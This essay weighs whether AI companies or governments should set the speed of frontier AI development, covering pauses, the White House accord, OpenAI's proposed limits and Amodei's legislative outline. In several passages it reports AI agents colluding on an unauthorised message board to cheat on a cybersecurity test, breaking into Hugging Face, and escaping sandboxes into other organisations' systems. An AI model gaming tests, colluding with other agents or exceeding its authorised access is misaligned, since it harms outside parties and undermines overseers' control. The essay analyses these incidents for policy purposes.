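# Insiders or Outside Regulators: Who Should Set the Speed of AI Development

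## What slowing AI means and who could do it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do most of that work. By late 2026 the people who run these companies were asking for outside restraints, while the US government was telling them to restrain themselves. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports three such requests made within hours of each other on 30 November 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an outline of laws that Congress could pass. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

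The Trump administration had little interest in this. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. President Trump had set out the official position in June in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which credits American leadership in AI partly to refusing "overly burdensome regulation". In September the main companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

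In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) suggests, with some sarcasm, that anyone who runs an AI company and fears its speed could slow it down. OpenAI's answer, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, is that without shared rules, cautious companies fall behind. How good that answer is depends on the kind of slowing, because "slowing AI" can mean several quite different things.

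### Pacing, pauses and bans

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, without stopping development. In the pacing Amodei describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), companies keep training models but take enough time to align them (get them to behave as people intend) and build safeguards, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. A pause is a temporary halt to training, internal use or release of new models, while a ban has no end date. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a push by Senator Bernie Sanders for something close to a ban, which would force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

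In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Pacing and pausing are less distinct than this suggests, since Anthropic has itself put off a training run and held back releases, which are pauses in the ordinary sense. Amodei's objection seems to be to a halt across the whole field.

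Slowing also differs from steering, which changes what people build rather than how fast they build it. The two are easy to confuse. Grace (2022) argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down too quickly, and she counted three things as slowing: less progress overall, a shift of people and money from riskier projects to other work, and a halt to some category of work until there is strong confidence in its safety. The second is steering, and the third is a bit of both. For years Amodei relied mainly on steering, hoping for a "race to the top" in which one company's safer practices push its rivals to adopt them. He now thinks steering still matters but is no longer enough at the current speed.

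The best-known request for a pause dates from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop for six months. Thousands of scientists, businesspeople and public figures signed it. But when a group of people who all thought AI dangerous debated a pause later that year, the organisers could find nobody to defend the plain six-month version, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. Most participants expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run, so the pause would have changed nothing. Chips would also keep improving while training was stopped, so progress might come in one jump afterwards instead of in steps that people could study (the debaters called this "compute overhang"). And the companies that cared most about safety would be the most likely to comply, and so to fall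 behind.

The debaters proposed better versions of a pause. A "surgical" pause would start just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the most informative models to study, and would last about as long as the nearest rival needed to catch up. If China were two years behind, the West could stop for slightly under two years. The leading company could also do this alone. But nobody knows for certain when the moment has come or how large the lead is. A "regulatory" pause would last until governments had set up an agency to examine new frontier models, roughly as the US Food and Drug Administration examines drugs. Others wanted a total stop, which even its defenders expected to hold for a few decades at most, because better methods and cheaper hardware would eventually let people train dangerous systems on ordinary computers.

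Amodei thinks the 2023 call "made little sense" at the time, because nobody could say what to do with the months gained. That year's models could not act coherently on their own or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares slowing down to study their risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in instructive ways, and Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before AI systems reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

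That is close to the surgical pause, and it has the same weakness. Someone has to judge that the moment has arrived, and at Anthropic that person runs a company that sells models. The bacteria comparison also applies only to technical research. Advocates of a regulatory pause wanted time to build an institution, which did not require capable models to experiment on. More than three years later, federal review of frontier models still depends on the companies' consent.

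### Four points of control

Someone can set the speed of AI development at four points: when a company starts a training run, when it starts using a new model to build the next one, when it releases a model, and when suppliers sell it chips. In the United States, companies control the first three. They set many of the rules they follow and write some of them into safety frameworks, which are published policies on the safeguards a company must have before its models pass stated capability thresholds.

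Training requires the largest commitments of time and computing power. In November Anthropic put off pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the decision and that he wanted better security and alignment first (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The delay will continue if he is not satisfied in January. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running AI, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". In both cases the company decided when to stop and what would justify resuming.

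Internal use is harder for outsiders to see. A new model can write code and run experiments for its successor long before customers use it, so a company that releases nothing may still be moving fast. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) that Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that Amodei said the wait could grow. Anthropic set this rule itself and could change it, and Landymore notes that Amodei acknowledged the wait is much shorter than the 60 days he has called for.

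The government has a limited role at the point of release. Anthropic's recent decision to pause the general release of new advanced models, reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), was again its own. But in May 2026 Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let federal officials evaluate new models before the public gets them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation coordinates the reviews. The June executive order added a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" and give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

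Early access lets officials find and raise problems but does not give them a veto. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) points to a clause in the order that bars reading it as authority to require licenses for developing or releasing models. It was also hard for outsiders to know what the reviews involve. In September, a group of policy advocates was still urging the president to publish the framework in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

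Chips are the exception, because frontier training takes enormous amounts of computing power and governments can watch and restrict the trade in the specialised chips that provide it. Nearly everyone in the 2023 debate who imagined an enforceable pause based it on governments monitoring chips at home and cutting off exports to countries that refused to join. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and Amodei wants it to keep doing so. Control over chips is the only control the US government firmly holds, but as the government uses it now, it slows companies abroad and does nothing to slow leading companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. By holding back Chinese rivals, it may give American companies more room to slow down if they choose to.

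### Insiders and external regulators

Insiders are the executives, directors and employees of the companies that build frontier AI. External regulators are the legislatures, agencies, courts and international bodies with legal power over those companies. Embedded evaluators fall between the two. They are independent examiners who work inside a company with nearly the same access as employees.

On 12 September 2026, Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace within nine hours of its publication. Berkowitz notes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls. The four agreed on little beyond the need to slow down. Amodei now wants a legal mandate. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human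 abilities grow, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure. Constantin points out that they do not say where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those details, it is hard to tell how much the plan would slow anyone. Some staff go further than their employers. VandeHei and Allen report that many at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' strongest internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones entirely.

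Governments disagree at least as much. While the White House was drafting a voluntary scheme, California and New York were passing laws on frontier models. In June 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury, a bipartisan group in Washington circulated a draft federal law that would temporarily preempt, or override, certain state AI laws. The Justice Department had meanwhile intervened in xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Someone who says that government should set the pace still has to say which government, since the federal government has been trying to limit what the states may do.

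### Why speed became urgent

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed in 2026. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. A model that writes good research code shortens the time to the next model, which writes better code and shortens the time again. Safety testing does not automatically speed up too, because part of it is people finding out what a new model does and deciding whether they trust it. Amodei says recursive self-improvement has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. He is describing his own company among others, but an outside estimate gives his claim some support. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

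The other reason is an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating what the agents had done and why. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, summarised them under the same title. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents running in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a cybersecurity test. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this cheating, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. Their most common stated aim was to learn how the test's automatic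 scoring worked, and they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

Most of this activity came from an internal model, so a check at release would have come too late. This is perhaps the strongest practical argument for controls on training and internal use. But the investigation has limits. OpenAI supplied the transcripts, and its agreement with the investigators did not cover how well its safeguards had worked or how far the break-in had reached. METR took no payment.

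The incident's implications for the speed of AI development are debatable. Extrapolating from it, Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". A sceptic could accept every finding and still conclude that OpenAI needed better containment, not that the whole industry needed to slow down. The attack supports a slower pace only if capabilities are growing faster than companies can repair failures of this kind. Amodei believes they are, and he notes that similar, less severe incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

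### From the 2023 letter to November 2026

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter for a six-month pause.
- May 2023: Leaders of OpenAI write that governance of the most powerful systems needs strong public oversight.
- November 2025: OpenAI raises the question of slowing development to study recursive self-improvement, Rediff (2025) reports.
- May 2026: Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to federal testing of new models before release.
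- 2 June 2026: Trump signs the executive order that sets up voluntary review.
- July 2026: OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face.
- July 2026: Staff at OpenAI and other AI companies, 1,134 in all, sign a letter that Constantin counts among the forerunners of OpenAI's proposal.
- 26 August 2026: METR publishes the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei calls for pacing, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis back him.
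- September 2026: OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models.
- September 2026: Altman asks the UN Security Council for shared standards for frontier AI.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei asks for legislation, Altman and Brockman for shared limits, and Hassabis backs a global pact.

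## The case for leaving the pace to the companies

American companies already decide when to train, use and release frontier models, so the case for company control is largely a defense of the status quo. The Trump administration defends it, as do many in Silicon Valley. *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (ABC News, 2026) reports that venture capitalists and AI founders at San Francisco's Tech Week in October were delighted with the White House's hands-off approach, from which they also stand to gain. But the better arguments for company control do not depend on their enthusiasm, and some come from executives who now want legislation as well.

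### What builders know and what they risk

Amodei gives perhaps the clearest account of why the builders matter so much. He argues that developers' choices affect the chance of disaster, so building AI is unlike rolling dice. Whether criminals can use a model for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developer built and how it tested them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trained it, how well researchers can see what is going on inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, much of the safety of AI comes from engineering decisions that no legislator is in a position to make. But Amodei adds that the risks also depend on "the societies that govern it", and that a developer may have to be required to hold a model back.

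AI developers are also the first to encounter the dangers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes several disclosures by AI companies in 2026. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which models got outside their test environments during testing. A regulator without access to those tests would have learned of the incidents only when the companies or the victims reported them.

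Seeing a danger early helps only if someone acts on it. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, OpenAI had the early knowledge this argument relies on, but its executives didn't act on it.

Companies can also act faster than legislatures. A chief executive can delay a training run with one decision, as happened at both Anthropic and OpenAI this autumn, while a legislature has to draft, debate and vote. A company can also correct a bad rule quickly, which matters because a sensible test for this year's models may be useless for next year's. But a company can loosen a rule just as quickly, and it will feel the most pressure to do so when a competitor is catching up.

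Self-interest also gives companies a reason to be careful, because a company that sells a dangerous product loses customers and may end up in court. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the commercial argument at the White House in September: "Safety is how trust is earned." Altman gave an example the same day, saying that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

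I would expect this incentive to work well for ordinary failures, such as a model that leaks customers' data.

The case for leaving the pace to the companies weakens as the possible harm grows. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for investors, which Basu describes, lays out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warns that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In such a catastrophe, which pacing is supposed to prevent, shareholders could lose no more than the value of their shares, and everyone else would bear the rest of the loss.

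### Sacks and the freedom to slow down

David Sacks gave the bluntest version of the administration's view within a day of Amodei's September call for pacing. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the two companies that they are the frontier, and that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, was "for you to agree not to build it". He objected to what the companies wanted in return. He said they should stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law, which restricts collusion between competitors, "so you can form a cartel", and stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause.

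Sacks went further in a Bloomberg interview on 14 September, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 covered in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). He argued that companies have a basic duty to make their products safe and should not offer to do so in exchange for legal exemptions. It felt to him as if the companies were haggling. He agreed with Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, that companies releasing unsafe technology could face civil and even criminal cases.

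This argument has considerable merit. An executive who thinks the next model is too dangerous to train can decide not to train it without anyone's permission, and a company that will slow down only in return for legal favours invites doubts about its motives (Sacks's charge of regulatory capture). He is also open to some rules, and told Bloomberg that national standards for transparency and auditing would be a good idea if the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies.

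Sacks also expects product liability to discipline the companies, so he does not rely on voluntary restraint alone. Courts enforce liability, and they are external regulators, though they mostly act after the harm. Constantin points out that Europe also chose liability over an approval process, and that from 9 December 2026 it treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person need not prove that the maker was careless. Amodei supports liability but thinks it is insufficient. In his November outline he asks for regulation as well, and he writes that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. That answers part of Sacks's complaint, at least for Anthropic. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, also calls liability vital but inadequate by itself, and writes that "the incentives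 do not line up" (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The harder problem is whether competitors can legally "agree" to slow down. Amodei had asked for an antitrust exemption so that they could hold the safety talks needed for a coordinated slowdown. Sacks thinks they don't need one. If he is wrong about the law, companies can slow down only one at a time, which is much less attractive. He also told Bloomberg that he opposed an industry-wide slowdown, and he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that worry about AI was "becoming a panic". So Sacks defends a company's right to slow down but doesn't think many companies should use it.

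### The race to the top

Amodei's "race to the top" is a more ambitious form of company control. Sacks wants each company to look after its own products, while Amodei thinks one careful company can make its competitors more careful too. He founded Anthropic partly on that theory, and he stresses that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

The process starts when a company shows that a practice is workable by adopting it before its rivals do. If the practice is a technical method, the company publishes it, and competitors can use it without repeating the research. Competitors may still see no reason to adopt the practice, but recruits can give them one. Anthropic has hired thousands of people, and Amodei says many joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. When one of them accepts an offer, Amodei asks them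 to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He says that once a few candidates have done this, other companies nearly always become much more interested in X.

Amodei has sometimes seen the same thing happen with customers and the media. A business that values a safeguard can ask every supplier for it, and a journalist who has written about one company's practice can ask its rivals why they lack it. Anthropic also publishes detailed risk analyses, which he hopes will improve public oversight. He compares all this to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because nobody coordinates it.

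It is plausible that rivals would copy practices that help Anthropic hire, since AI companies compete hard for a small pool of researchers. The evidence is weaker. It is mainly Amodei's recollections, and in them he does not name a practice or a company that copied it. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that rivals may overestimate how much a practice helps with hiring, because candidates who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture and so have a reason to praise the practice whether or not it mattered to them. He thinks the effects are usually good anyway.

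One practice, outside examination, did seem to spread. In September Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, and later that month six companies, including Anthropic, promised the White House that they would use external auditors or evaluators. Amodei notes the resemblance. But the companies made that promise in a meeting with the president, after months of embarrassing security failures, so it is hard to say how much Anthropic's example influenced them. The promise also allows for ordinary auditors, who need not have anything close to an employee's access.

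Amodei admits that the theory has a drawback. A company can do more to make its rivals improve when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has made many mistakes in managing this tension over six years, and that it has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that requires sacrifice, but says that at other times it doesn't.

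Mowshowitz's main reply is that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, because they copy some of its safety practices and also try to match its models. Whether that is a good trade depends on how safe the "top" in "race to the top" is. Amodei believes that careful work can make the risks very small, but Mowshowitz complains that he asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. He also points to a footnote in which Amodei says that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in front. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep some of its influence.

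The mechanism is also weaker for pacing than for safety methods. A rival that copies a published safety method loses little and may end up with a better product, but copying a six-week delay sets it back six weeks. Recruits and customers would have to care a great deal about delays to make up for the lost time, and Amodei's request for legislation suggests that he does not expect them to.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

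The administration's preference for self-restraint became a written agreement on 29 September 2026, when six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI (which the White House has since listed as SpaceX) and Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six. The title is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. The subtitle, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Duball quotes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the contents better.

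The text is about a page long and sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. It originally had no dates, and the companies did not agree on any until 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The table combines Mascellino's description of the four layers with the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

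| Layer | What it is for | Dates agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and preventing unintended hacking | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Checking that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Team in place by 31 December 2026 |
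| External auditor or evaluator | Assessing independently whether the controls work | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing an audit |
| Independent board committee | Receiving reports from the other three layers and making sure that the company fixes problems | Companies "aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

This is a reasonable outline of how a large company might police itself. The first layer covers training as well as release, which is important after the Hugging Face attack. The auditor gives the board a source of information other than management. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

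The accord leaves the companies much to decide. They will meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, so they will help write the criteria they are examined against. They also choose their auditors. Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, imagines a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls, agrees to a narrow review of them and then issues a favourable report. Her firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who may perform them, but the gap she describes is real.

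None of the four layers sets the speed of development. A company could carry out all four and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow, as long as it monitored the model and dealt with the problems it found. A bad audit might lead the board to delay a release, but the decision would be up to the board.

The accord also has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that it lists no consequences for a company that ignores it. The signatories left open the possibility that lawmakers might eventually turn the measures into laws or regulations. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, according to Basu.

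As of 6 December there was little compliance to judge. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, but it had committed to that before the accord existed. The news for the group as a whole was a set of deadlines, announced in a White House statement that The Jerusalem Post quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan stresses that the pledges remain voluntary. The companies took more than two months to agree on dates for forming a team and hiring an auditor, which fits poorly with the claim that they can act in days. Still, outsiders can check whether the deadlines are met. By February it should be clear whether each company has hired an auditor and whether its board committee has met, though the quality of the audits may still be unclear.

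### OpenAI's shared limits

The accord deals with how each company supervises itself. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would have the companies accept the same limits on what they build. In OpenAI's post, Altman and Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and they credit commercial competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. They also recognise that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. But they write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future, and that every frontier company should be willing to make the same commitment.

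Their two principles are adjustable limits relative to people and proof of safeguards at each threshold. Constantin reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A company whose staff could no longer follow what its models were doing would presumably have to stop there until they could.

If every leading company stopped at the same threshold, none would lose its place by stopping, which would fix the main weakness of the race to the top. This approach would also keep the advantages of company control, since people who know the models would set the thresholds and could revise them.

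For now, however, the proposal has no numbers, timetable or enforcement, so any company could endorse both principles today without changing its plans. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, calls OpenAI's post a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems a little harsh, because a threshold tied to human monitoring would be a limit if somebody defined it and tested for it. Altman and Brockman also concede that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, which takes the largest decision away from the companies.

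Even a precise version would need the companies to settle the antitrust question that Amodei and Sacks disagree about, because a common ceiling on capability is an agreement between competitors to hold back their products. Sacks has told the companies to go ahead and agree, but he has also accused them of wanting a cartel.

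## The case for governments setting the pace by law

OpenAI's shared limits give government no role, as Parekh notes in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026). In an essay of the same day, Amodei asks for a law and an agency that could stop a training run. The argument for such a law is that people outside the companies would suffer most of the harm from a mistake, that only law binds every company, and that only public bodies have a mandate to decide for everyone.

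### Who suffers from a mistake

A company that delays a model bears the whole loss itself, in sales and in its lead over competitors. Most of the benefit goes to outsiders, who never learn that the delay prevented an attack on them. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. For example, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI isolated them. Economists expect a firm left to itself to do too much of whatever causes such harm, which for an AI company would mean moving too fast.

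This can happen even if everyone involved is sincere. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, is willing to assume that Amodei's worry is genuine. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that when Amodei called for slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. He adds in his newsletter that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale, which went ahead on 19 November.

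Executives would also suffer in a global catastrophe, which probably explains some of their caution. This doesn't remove the problem, because an executive bears only one person's share of the harm, while the gains from being first go mostly to the company and its owners.

Delay also hurts outsiders. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and if AI speeds up medicine, more people will die this way with each month of delay. This weakens the externality argument for going slowly, but it may strengthen the case for public decision, because outsiders can be harmed whichever pace the company chooses.

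### A rule for every company

Anthropic's waiting periods show how much competition shortens the delay a company will adopt on its own. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the law should make companies wait 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build its successor. Anthropic, acting alone, waits 14 days. The Straits Times links the gap to pressure from investors and rivals. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is more critical, arguing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do.

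Whichever reading is fairer, the gap is good evidence for legislation, because the same person, facing the same risk, chose a much longer wait if everyone had to observe it. In his November essay, Amodei made a similar point about Anthropic's six-week training delay. ABC News reports that he called it "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

A law also applies to companies that did not sign the White House accord, such as Microsoft and Amazon, and to companies founded later. It carries penalties as well. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government backs them with serious penalties.

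This case has two large qualifications. American law does not bind Chinese developers, and by Amodei's own account, the big AI companies have had something close to a veto over the laws meant to bind them. His account is in a long post from early December, which appears in Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). In 2024, when California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models, Amodei concluded that it would almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive. He drafted several alternative versions and tried to soften the industry's opposition. The companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

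Amodei says the same thing happened with SB 53, the California law that followed in 2025. Its drafters had to compromise until one large company besides Anthropic stopped opposing it. This is only his side, given while defending Anthropic against some safety advocates who think it helped water these bills down. But if he is roughly right, a law that applies to every company can only be as strict as some of them will accept.

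### A mandate to decide

How fast AI should develop is partly a technical question, but it is also a choice between people who would gain from faster progress and people it would put at risk, and engineers have no special authority over that choice. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself mainly on these grounds. Amodei accepts part of this objection, writing that society must have a say in how people use AI and that a slower pace would leave more time for public debate.

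Polls give the argument some support, though perhaps not strong support. The Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults in August 2024 how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 59% answered "not too much" or none. When Pew asked about the US government's ability to regulate AI effectively, 62% gave those answers. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed.

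So Americans seemed to want rules but to have little trust in the people who would write them. Both surveys were done before the Hugging Face attack, and neither included a question about who should decide when a company may train its next model.

The midterm elections of November 2026 are more recent evidence. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes them as partly a backlash against AI, data centres and Silicon Valley's influence on policy. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority. The result gives them a mandate of sorts, but people who voted against data centres were not expressing a view on recursive self-improvement, and any bill will still need President Trump's signature.

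### Amodei's plan and his five principles

Amodei's September essay set out three steps, though he did not insist on their order. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made agreement difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic could take the first step alone, but the rest depended on governments.

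In November he turned the plan into an outline for legislation. It has five principles, which Parekh says would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess each frontier model when it starts training the model or using it internally, as well as at release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a release or a training run.
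- **Embedded evaluators.** These would become compulsory, and they would check that safety practices work as the company describes them.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** For 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
- **Pacing the frontier.** An agency would block the training or deployment of models that pass capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

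This is much more than Anthropic asked for in 2025, when it supported SB 53. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that transparency laws, export controls and the collection of data on jobs "are not enough". The same month, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed that developers test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publish what they find and answer to an agency with authority to act on the results. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* added that each developer should have at least one independent evaluator publish a review of its testing. The November outline goes further by covering training. Parekh thinks the testing and pacing principles together come close to requiring a licence to train, since the government could stop a training run even if nobody saw an imminent danger. He calls this the most far-reaching idea in the essay and the one that got the least attention.

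In September Amodei also suggested limiting the computing power that companies may use for capabilities research. According to Johnson, Amodei remains open to that but is more "enthusiastic" about blocking models that lack matching safeguards, because a company can then speed up by making its models safer. But a regulator can count chips far more easily than it can judge whether safety has kept up with capability. Parekh also points out that a cap on computing power, unlike thresholds, would directly reduce demand for chips, so the industry has its own reasons to prefer thresholds.

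Some advocates want the agency to have blanket authority to block a model. Amodei prefers a defined process, such as one in which the agency has to justify itself to a court. He concedes that this sounds like a company protecting itself. But he argues that agencies that have to explain their decisions tend to be more rigorous than those that can block whatever they like, which often escape any disciplined procedure and end up approving things more loosely. That is plausible, though he offers it as an observation and names no agency. His argument also doesn't settle whether training continues while the court deliberates. If it does, a company could finish the model before the judge rules, but if it stops, the agency has most of the power that Amodei wants to limit.

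### What a waiting period would do to the pace

The waiting period is the most precise of the five principles, so we can estimate roughly how much it would slow development. Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 120 days and uses each model as the main tool for building the next. Five generations take 600 days. If the company must wait 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range, before starting work on each generation, each one takes 195 days and five take 975. The company reaches the same model a little over a year later.

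This overstates the rule's effect because it assumes that no useful work gets done during the wait. The company would still have its older model. If research with that model went half as fast, the company would do 37.5 days' worth of work in a 75-day wait, and the total would fall to about 788 days.

| Wait before each generation | Five generations, if work stops during the wait | Five generations, if work continues at half speed |
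|---|---|---|
| None | 600 days | 600 days |
| 14 days (Anthropic's own rule) | 670 days | 635 days |
| 60 days | 900 days | 750 days |
| 75 days | 975 days | 788 days |
| 90 days | 1,050 days | 825 days |

Häggström makes a similar calculation for Anthropic's 14 days. He supposes that six more generations would take AI beyond anyone's control, so 14 days for each would add only 84 days, which he finds pitiful.

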